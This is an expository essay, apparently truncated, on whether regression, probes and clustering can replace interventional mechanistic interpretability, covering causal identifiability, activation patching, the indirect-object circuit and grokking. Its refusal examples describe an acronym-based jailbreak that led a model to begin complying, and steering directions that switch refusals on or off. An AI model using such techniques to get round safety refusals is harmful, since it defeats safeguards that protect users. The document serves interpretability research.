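# Can Ordinary Statistics Replace Mechanistic Interpretability?

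## Statistical tools, causal methods and the questions they answer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers learn very little from reading the weights, so interpretability researchers try to find out what the network computes between input and output. One approach is to record the numbers that arise inside the network while it runs and analyse them with ordinary statistics, such as regression, classification and clustering. The other is to change some of those numbers during a run and observe the effect on the output. Many researchers reserve the name *mechanistic interpretability* for work that includes such interventions. This work usually takes more computing and more of a researcher's time than fitting a regression, so it matters in practice whether the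 regression could do the same job.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and outputs one token at a time. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. The vector at each token position, which the layers update in turn, is called the *residual stream*. Any value the network computes internally while processing an input is called an *activation*.

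Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head scores how relevant the current and earlier positions are to the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings over a mixture of information in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on every position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part overwrites the residual stream. Each adds its result to it. If h stands for the vectors at all positions, and one leaves out some rescaling, a layer computes

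h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additivity as central because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

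Individual neurons are a poor unit of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for *features*, which are directions or units in activation space that they take to represent one concept. A direction is a fixed vector w, and the dot product w·h measures how far an activation h points along it.

### The statistical tools

Statistical analysis of a model starts with a table of data. To build it, researchers run the model on many inputs, record the activation hᵢ at a chosen layer and position for each input i, and often attach a label yᵢ, such as the length of the sentence or whether the text is in French.

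Linear regression predicts a numerical label. It chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)².

Logistic classification predicts a yes-or-no label, and gives the probability of a yes as p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

A simple model of either sort is called a *probe* when researchers fit it to activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the set-up with two models. The original model is trained for its own task and stays fixed throughout. A separate classifier, the probe, uses its own labelled data to predict a property from the original model's activations at some layer. For example, the original model might classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, while the probe predicts which words are nouns. The property's *decodability* is how well the probe recovers it.

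Two further tools need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. The first component is the unit vector v that maximises Σᵢ (v·(hᵢ − h̄))², where h̄ is the average activation, and each later component does the same among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. Jeffrey Elman used PCA as early as 1991 to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

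Clustering sorts activations into groups of near neighbours. The common k-means version chooses k centres μ to minimise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ(i)‖², where μ(i) is the centre nearest to activation hᵢ. When researchers already have two labelled groups, they often skip the fitting and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. This difference of means is about the crudest statistic available, and it is used very often.

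### Ablation, patching and circuits

An *intervention* is a deliberate change researchers make to an internal value during a run to see how the output changes. One common form is *steering*, in which they add a multiple of a direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way.

An *ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Researchers can also ablate a single direction w in an activation h, leaving the rest unchanged, by replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. If the model then loses an ability, the ability depended on something they removed. If nothing changes, that is weaker evidence that the removed part was unused, because another pathway may preserve the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues point out.

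*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. Suppose a model refuses one request and answers another. If copying a single activation from the run on the first request into the run on the second produces a refusal, that activation carried something the refusal depends on.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeating pattern. Given "ABABA", some attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier "A", and the model predicts "B". A circuit's components may be attention heads and MLPs, or features. *Circuit tracing* builds a graph of how features influence one another and the output on one prompt, then tests the graph by intervention.

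### Four questions about a refusal

Chat models learn in training to decline harmful requests. Suppose that one of them has just done so. A researcher might want to know any of four things about it:

1. What information is present? Do the activations reveal that the request is harmful?
2. What information does the model use? Would the refusal go away if that information did?
3. By what steps does the model get from the words of the request to the refusal?
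4. What will the model do next? Can an observer tell that a refusal is coming before it arrives?

Arguments about statistics and mechanism often slide between these, and an answer to one can leave the others wide open.

Probes are best suited to questions about presence, because a probe measures whether information is available in a representation but not whether the model uses it causally (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, so a classifier that has learned one will look as if it had learned the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by using the model's mistakes. In three open chat models, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centre and those of accepted harmless requests to get another. They then checked which centre was closer to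 the exceptions: harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the exceptions were mostly closer to the centre that matched their harmfulness. A few tokens later, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn, they were closer to the centre that matched the model's behaviour, although in Llama 2 only in the later layers. They used only averages and angles to show that both kinds of information are present and are easiest to read at different tokens.

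Belinkov says a main limitation of probing is that it cannot show whether the original model uses what the probe finds. Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering. They took the difference of means for harmfulness at the earlier position and for refusal at the later one, and added each to the activations of harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much weaker than the refusal direction. Since both directions could cause refusals, the researchers tried to separate them by appending a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if not. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction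 generally left it at "No".

That is decent evidence that the two directions have different effects, and clustering could not have supplied it. But it supports only a narrow claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims on a ladder from association to intervention to counterfactual, with refusal as its worked example. It argues that a successful intervention shows that changing a particular activation changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

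Directions that differ geometrically can also have similar effects on behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and clustered them. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals grouped together, away from those for refusals where the model lacked the ability or the request was too vague. Yet steering along the different directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. The clusters described real differences in the activations, but the directions did not work as separate controls.

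Knowing that a refusal depends on some direction doesn't explain the steps that led the model to refuse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. When a user directly asks how to make a bomb, the graph shows roughly the following steps. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons, which combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activate features for dangerous requests, which combine with features for a dialogue between a user and an assistant to activate features for harmful requests and refusals. These promote "I", the word that very often begins Claude's refusals.

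Knowing the steps is most useful when one of them fails. The same researchers studied a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into complying, in which the word "bomb" was hidden in the initials of a phrase. The model spelled the word out and began to comply before it refused. When it had just written "BOMB", features for bombs were active but those for *making* one were not. When the researchers switched on a making-a-bomb feature at that token, at ten times its later strength, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Amplifying more general bomb features never raised the chance of an immediate refusal above 6%. A probe for the topic of bombs would presumably have worked at that token without revealing what had gone wrong.

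Such accounts take a lot of effort to produce and succeed only some of the time. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs describe a more readable substitute that imitates the original model imperfectly, so they also intervene on the original.

Someone who only wants to predict whether a model will refuse a prompt may not need causal methods. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) gave a model malicious and benign prompts with an instruction to refuse the malicious ones. They trained a linear probe on the prompt's activations to predict, before the model generated any tokens, whether it would comply. The probe made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold calibrated on separate data. It did so for 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. Because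 the model had been told to refuse malicious prompts, the probe may have detected maliciousness rather than the model's decision. That hardly matters for prediction, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who interpreted the probe's direction as the model's decision. The probes were also less reliable when the eventual output was long, and they could not predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong.

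### What "mechanistic" means

Whether statistics can replace mechanistic interpretability depends partly on what "mechanistic" means. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic work discovers causal mechanisms that explain how a network gets from input to output through its intermediate activations. This excludes tests that look only at inputs and outputs, as well as work that describes the structure of activations or correlates them with inputs without intervening. In the broad technical sense, any research that describes a model's internals counts. The other two uses are cultural, with one referring to work by a particular community that grew up around AI safety and the other to interpretability research in general.

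The history of the term "mechanistic interpretability" explains some of the confusion about its meaning. Chris Olah coined it and first used it publicly in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image classifiers from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. The idea was to reverse engineer a network much as a programmer might work back from compiled code to readable source. That suggests finding causes and effects, but it also suggests examining the network's internals, and many later papers did only the second. Some researchers, by contrast, want a complete causal path from input to output. Even induction heads don't meet that standard, since they are one component of a longer path.

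Surveys disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define the field as the study of the mechanisms that let a network solve a whole class of problems, as opposed to the reasons for one particular decision. They include both reverse engineering, which breaks a network into parts and tries to determine what each part does, and concept-based work, which starts from a human concept and looks for a part that matches. Probes are concept-based, although they warn that probes detect correlations and not causal variables. Barez and colleagues are stricter, requiring both engagement with a model's internals and causal claims that rest on intervention. Under their definition, a probe qualifies only once somebody has used the direction it found to intervene on the model.

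In the broad sense of mechanistic interpretability, a logistic regression on the residual stream is already part of the field, so it cannot replace the field. The dispute is real only in the narrow sense, which excludes the regression until someone intervenes on the model. The question is then what the intervention shows that the regression had not already shown.

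## What observation alone can establish

Doctors and economists often have plenty of records and few experiments, so they have long had to ask what they can learn about causes from records alone. Their statistical theory gives fairly precise conditions under which records can replace an experiment, and those conditions also apply to neural networks.

### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, the rungs of a "ladder of causation". The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates them with medical examples.

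- *Association* is about seeing. What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease? The quantity of interest is p(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold.
- *Intervention* is about doing. If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? The quantity is now p(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that somebody sets x, whatever value it would otherwise have had.
- *Counterfactual* questions look back at a single case. I took aspirin and my headache went away, but was it the aspirin that stopped it?

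Pearl argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that a shop cannot predict from sales records alone what will happen if it doubles a price, because customers will react to the change. The shop may have charged high prices in the past only during shortages, when nobody could buy the product elsewhere. Experiments are also limited, since researchers who gave patients a drug cannot see how the same patients would have done without it.

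In a network, x might be an activation and y the model's output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the effect of an internal value z on input x as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the value z takes in a normal run, and z₂ is the value researchers put in its place. A recording supplies the left-hand term. To get the right-hand term, researchers must make the change or know enough about the network to calculate what the change would do.

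### The ladder applied to refusal

Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. The table shows their refusal example at each rung, where h is the activations at some layer and y is whether the model refuses.

| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h predict refusal, so that p(y given h) differs from p(y)? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | This layer represents or computes refusal. |
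| Intervention | Does replacing h change how often the model refuses? | Changing h changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks. |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change to h would have produced a refusal? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

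An association between h and refusal doesn't establish that changing h would change the refusal, because other explanations can fit the same data. An earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both. For example, Mueller and colleagues suggest that a model might refuse because a request is toxic, or because of a superficial correlate such as the mention of a particular demographic group. If the two usually occur together in the data, a probe for toxicity will predict refusals well in either case.

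A successful intervention shows that changing h is sufficient to change the behaviour, so h is not merely correlated with it. It does not show that h is necessary for the behaviour, since another pathway might produce the same effect.

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims require still more. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and someone asks whether it would have answered "Rome" if its layer 5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's account, answering this takes three steps: inferring from the observed run whatever else determined the answer, making the change, and recomputing the output with those inferred factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step.

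This objection seems too strict for raw activations, because researchers can rerun a prompt, unlike a patient's treatment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that a network has no internal randomness, so the input and the change to its activations together determine the result. If researchers also fix the random choice of output token, the patched run is the counterfactual. The objection is stronger for a concept such as honesty, because someone has to decide which activations would differ if the model were less honest.

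The same researchers ran a pilot study of how often the wording of interpretability papers goes beyond the evidence. A language model, with some human checking, graded 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used language suited to a higher rung than the method behind them. Excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the figure to 47%. The results depend heavily on the grading rules, which treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while many researchers use the word to mean only "can be decoded from". The study is evidence of loose wording, but it does not show how many of the findings are wrong.

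### Estimands and identifiability

In statistics, an *estimand* is the quantity whose exact value would answer the question, and an *estimator* is a procedure for approximating that quantity from data.

A probe measures how well a concept can be decoded from a model's activations. Someone who wants to control the model needs to know how its output changes when they change those activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of mismatch between what is measured and what is needed among the field's main failure modes. In its example, researchers report that a concept is linearly decodable as evidence that the network computes it. Raising the probe's accuracy from 92% to 99% would not help them, because it would only show that the concept can be decoded more accurately.

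Choosing the right estimand is not enough if the data cannot determine it. An estimand is *identifiable* when every hypothesis that fits the available evidence gives it the same value. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them and weighing them, however carefully, will never tell them apart, but bringing a magnet close will. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces random error but cannot separate hypotheses that predict the same data.

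### A network with two units

A very small network shows all of this in a few lines of algebra. Let c be a concept that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, such as whether a review is favourable. The network has two internal units and one output:

h₁ = c, h₂ = c + ε, y = 2h₂.

Here ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of c. The output y depends only on h₂, so setting h₁ to any value does not affect y.

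Now fit a linear probe that predicts c as w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. Its average squared error is

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₂²σ².

This is zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the best probe for the concept puts all its weight on h₁, which is a clean copy of c, and none on h₂, which is a noisy one. The output does not depend on h₁, so steering along the probe's direction would not change the output.

It would be wrong to blame statistics for this, since a regression with a different target gets the right answer. Predict the output y, rather than the concept c, from the same two units. The average squared error is now

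(2 − w₁ − w₂)² + (2 − w₂)²σ²,

which is zero only when w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. Those are the network's true weights, and nobody had to intervene to find them.

Recovering the weights depends on the noise. If σ² = 0, h₁ and h₂ are always equal and the error becomes (2 − w₁ − w₂)². Every pair of weights that sums to 2 then fits perfectly, including (0, 2), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3). The weights are therefore not identifiable from these data, and more examples would not help, because in every example the units are either both +1 or both −1.

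If we set h₁ to −1 and keep h₂ at +1, a combination that never arises by itself, the candidate weights give different outputs. The weights (0, 2) give 2, (1, 1) give 0, and (2, 0) give −2. A single run with these settings produces y = 2, so −w₁ + w₂ = 2. Together with w₁ + w₂ = 2, that leaves only (0, 2). Reading the weights off the network would also identify them.

Regression can therefore support a causal conclusion without contradicting Pearl's ladder. In the noisy case, observation was sufficient because, beyond the data, we knew that the output depends only on the two recorded units, the relationship is linear, and the units sometimes differ. Pearl's claim is about what data can establish without such facts. Whether regression can replace intervention in a real network depends on how many of these facts hold there.

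### The best case for statistics

An epidemiologist who studies diet and heart disease cannot measure most of the relevant causes and may not know which came first. Researchers who study a neural network can record every activation, and they know the order of computation because a later layer cannot affect an earlier one within a single pass. They also know that the input is the network's only external cause. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat a network's computation graph as its full causal graph.

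This removes much of the usual worry about hidden common causes. Let h be the complete residual stream at some layer, at every token position. Everything the model computes afterwards is a fixed function of h, so an earlier layer can influence the output only by way of h. For any state that actually occurs, observing it and setting it must then have the same consequences:

p(y | h) = p(y | do(h)).

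For whole layers, then, observation and intervention lead to the same conclusions. This no longer holds for a single attention head or direction, which is what researchers nearly always want to study.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use these advantages directly. They predict each component's activation from the activations of components computed earlier, using the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights form a graph of which components depend on which. The model's architecture fixes the direction of each arrow in the graph, so the regression only has to determine which arrows exist. Other methods that infer causal graphs from data usually have to work out the directions too, and some have done well on artificial benchmarks only because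 the variables' variances revealed their order.

### What still stands in the way

Yin and colleagues describe the result as a tractable surrogate for the network's computation, not as a true causal model. They say the assumptions behind the usual identifiability theorems hold only approximately.

One reason is that any practical analysis leaves something out. The residual stream carries contributions from all earlier layers, including components the researchers did not model. If they work with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, they also lose whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the two-unit network, if somebody records only h₁ and regresses y on it, the fitted weight is 2, exactly as if h₁ drove the output. Leaving h₂ out of the measurements has introduced a hidden common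 cause, although there was none when the whole network was measured.

The noiseless version of the example illustrates *collinearity*, where some predictors are nearly or exactly combinations of others. The problem is worse in a network than the example may suggest, because the same prompt always gives the same activations. What looks like noise in h₂ can only be variation among prompts that changes h₂ without changing h₁. If the prompts provide little of this variation, estimates become very imprecise. Suppose the output also varies independently, with standard deviation s, because of parts of the network that nobody recorded. With n examples, the standard error of the weight on h₂ is then roughly s / (σ√n). If σ falls from 1 to 0.01, researchers need 10,000 times as many examples for the same precision.

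When a dictionary has more features than the dataset has sentences, the features are exactly collinear, and infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. In one of their analyses, Yin and colleagues had 32,768 SAE features per layer and 8,551 sentences. Only the penalty can then distinguish between the sets of weights, and the set it favors may not match the network. In the noiseless two-unit case, a penalty on the squares of the weights selects (1, 1), which is wrong. The lasso penalty, which adds up their absolute sizes, is the same for (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), so it can't separate them.

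Attention, the rescaling steps and the MLPs are all nonlinear, so a linear regression gives only the best straight-line approximation over the prompts in the data. Yin and colleagues argue that a real dependency will generally still produce a nonzero weight. They also tried a nonlinear version of their method, which found essentially the same graph but took much more computation.

Regression can easily miss units that determine the output. Let y = h₁h₂, where each unit is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Flipping either unit flips the output, yet both regression weights are zero. If h₂ is instead +1 in three quarters of cases, the weight on h₁ becomes 0.5, even though only the mixture of inputs has changed and the network is the same. This kind of multiplication is common in transformers, where attention multiplies one set of internal values by another.

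Making a model more flexible can fix a poor fit but cannot supply cases missing from the data. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a lower bound on the error for a class of simple causal models. If two models both fit the observations perfectly but disagree about 40% of the possible interventions, any method that learns from observations alone will, in the worst case, be wrong about at least 20% of the interventions on average. The bound depends on which configurations appear in the data, not on how often they appear, so it does not shrink as the sample grows.

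They also demonstrated the problem with image classifiers, which they trained on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. Ordinary test data could not have distinguished a network that relied on shape from one that relied on colour.

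To find out what information each network used, the researchers repeatedly chose an edit for which the remaining explanations predicted different results, then discarded those whose predictions were wrong. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The method guarantees a correct result only if the true explanation is among the initial candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, some of the guarantees failed without warning, and twenty further interventions, chosen at random, revealed only 69% of the failures.

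If h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input the model will ever receive, the weights (0, 2) and (2, 0) make identical forecasts, and a researcher who only needs forecasts can use either. The choice matters to a researcher who plans to change h₁ or expects new inputs on which the units differ. Jailbreaks may be such inputs, since people design them to be unlike ordinary requests.

### How researchers gather data and how they analyse them

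"Observational" and "interventional" describe how researchers obtained their data. Regression, averages and confidence intervals are ways of analysing data of either kind, so statistical and causal methods can be used together, though people often describe them as rivals. For example, researchers could set h₁ and h₂ to random values, record y each time and run the same regression as before. The randomisation would break the link between the two units, so the regression would give weights of (0, 2) even if the units always agree in normal use.

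Asiaee applies this thinking to activation patching. In one experiment, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Let g be the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Researchers run the original prompt, a corrupted version, and the corrupted version again with some attention heads patched from the original run. The share of the behaviour that the patch restores is

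Δ = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_original − g_corrupted),

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The estimand is the average of Δ over a stated population of prompts and interventions, and like any average it needs a margin of error. Asiaee tested circuits of between 3 and 13 heads, and all of them recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour. With 2,000 samples, a simple method gave margins of about 7 percentage points, far too wide to rank the circuits. A method that takes account of how little the scores varied cut the margins to about half a point.

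The choice of interventions can matter more than the sampling error. Asiaee also compressed a handwritten-digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped some of the units' values with those from another image and checked whether the compressed and original networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, it agreed only 68.9% of the time. A claim that the small network "behaves like" the large one under intervention therefore means little unless the interventions are specified.

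Confidence intervals deal with estimation and, as Asiaee says, do not address identification. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that causal methods also depend on identification assumptions. To conclude from patching that a circuit produces a behaviour, one must assume that the circuit includes all the relevant pathways, that the patch did not activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour of interest. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of 30 papers, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. A smaller audit of ten papers, which did search the main text, also found no dedicated section, though six papers discussed their assumptions in part. Still, an intervention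 avoids only some of the assumptions that a regression needs, and it requires others of its own.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat the whole field as part of statistics. They observe that an explanation of a model reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, just as an ordinary statistic, such as a mean, reduces a complicated dataset. Formally, a *statistic of a function* takes a function f, a distribution of inputs and perhaps one particular input, and returns a short list of numbers. Probes and SAEs fit this definition, and Bordt and colleagues say that many mechanistic methods "literally perform statistical research" on a dataset of activations. Any of these methods can then be tested the way a p-value is, by asking which specific question the number can be used to answer and which questions people wrongly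 use it to answer.

This is hard to dispute as a description of what many interpretability researchers do. But it supports replacing interventions less than it may seem to, because the definition also covers derivatives, average patching effects, and explanations that work by perturbing a model's input. If all of these are statistics, a method can be statistical whether or not it needs an intervention.

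## What circuits found by intervention have shown

Much of the case for interventions rests on a few behaviours that researchers have analysed in detail. They also relied heavily on ordinary statistics, so each study gives some idea of how much a probe or a cluster analysis would have shown by itself.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching needs two prompts that are alike except in the detail under study. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". The procedure takes three runs:

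1. In the clean run, the model processes the France prompt and answers "Paris". Researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Germany prompt and answers "Berlin".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Germany prompt again, but researchers replace one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

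Researchers usually measure how far the answer moves back towards "Paris" in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| Run | "Paris" | "Berlin" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Patched | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The formula from Asiaee's experiment gives (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75, so the patch has restored 75% of the difference. Subtracting one city's score from the other's cancels anything that raises both scores by the same amount.

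The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. If both prompts ask about capitals, a head that recognises such questions will have much the same output in both runs, so patching it does nothing, although the model may be unable to answer without it. The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose two heads both carry the answer and either is enough. Copying either head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores "Paris", which suggests that both heads matter. Copying either head's corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the answer, so this experiment would miss both.

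### Ablations, paths and shortcuts

Ablation raises a similar problem, because researchers have to put something in place of what they remove. If a unit's value is 9 or 11 depending on which name appears in the prompt, zero ablation sets it to 0, a value it never normally takes. Mean ablation sets it to 10, which removes the information about which name appeared but keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that there was a name. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another randomly chosen prompt, so the replacement is always a value that occurs in practice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average as a baseline.

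An ordinary patch also changes everything downstream, so it can't show whether a head writes the answer itself or feeds another head that does. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to separate the two. To test the path from head A to head B, they rerun the original prompt with A's output replaced and all other heads frozen at their original values, and record the input B would receive. They then run the original prompt again, replacing only B's input with the recorded one. Any effect on the answer must have travelled from A to B without passing through another head.

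Every patch needs its own run, which becomes expensive when a model has thousands of components. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output score m changes as an activation a changes:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a.

This takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. It assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in a component, so it can badly underestimate a component's effect when small changes to the component have no effect but large ones do.

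### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence from Asiaee's experiment, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of their examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56. At that difference, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

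The researchers worked backwards from the output. Three heads directly raised the score of "Mary", and these attended mainly to "Mary" earlier in the sentence. To check that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, the researchers passed names through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They then found four more heads that made the first three attend to "Mary" and not "John", and kept tracing back in this way to the input words. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

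| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
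| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are disabled |

A probe on the S-inhibition heads would presumably have found both the repeated name and its position. It could not have shown how much each contributes, because in ordinary sentences the two signals always point to the same person. This is the collinearity problem again. Wang and colleagues broke the link by patching in outputs from altered sentences, where the position signal was normal or reversed (P = 1 or −1) and the name signal was normal, unrelated or reversed (T = 1, 0 or −1). The average logit difference was roughly

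2.31P + 0.99T.

Position therefore had more than twice the effect of the name itself. The formula is a linear summary like one from a regression, but the data came from patching.

Surprisingly, when the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Observation might have hinted at this, since four of the eight backup heads already resembled name movers in normal runs and clustering could have grouped them together. But it could not have shown that they would compensate for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

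Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's *faithfulness* by mean-ablating every head outside it, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They tested *completeness* by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the logit differences that remained. These were similar when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, also 87% of the original difference, so the circuit is faithful but misses something substantial.

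A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Judging by faithfulness alone could therefore have favoured the smaller circuit, although it was the worse account. Removing heads at random showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse the model. When they added "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

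Observational work has since used the circuit as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for signs of failure in GPT-2 Small's sparse features, and it uses this task partly so that its findings can be compared with the known circuit.

### Modular addition

The second case relied much more on statistics. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

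The network turned out to add numbers much as one adds hours on a clock, by turning a hand. It represents a number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the frequency. Its attention and MLP layers then combine the two angles using the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One frequency would separate the candidates poorly, since some wrong answer always scores about 0.998. The network adds up five frequencies, whose waves all peak together only at the right answer.

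The researchers found this structure with the Fourier transform, an old statistical tool that rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. It requires no intervention. Six frequencies stood out in the network's representation of its inputs, but later parts of the network appeared to make significant use of only five. A probe on the inputs alone would have counted the sixth with the others.

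They then used ordinary least squares regression to fit the network's outputs as a weighted sum of the five predicted cosine terms, which explained 95% of the variance. They also sorted the neurons by frequency, which is a form of clustering. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variance, and each group contributed only to the outputs at its own frequency.

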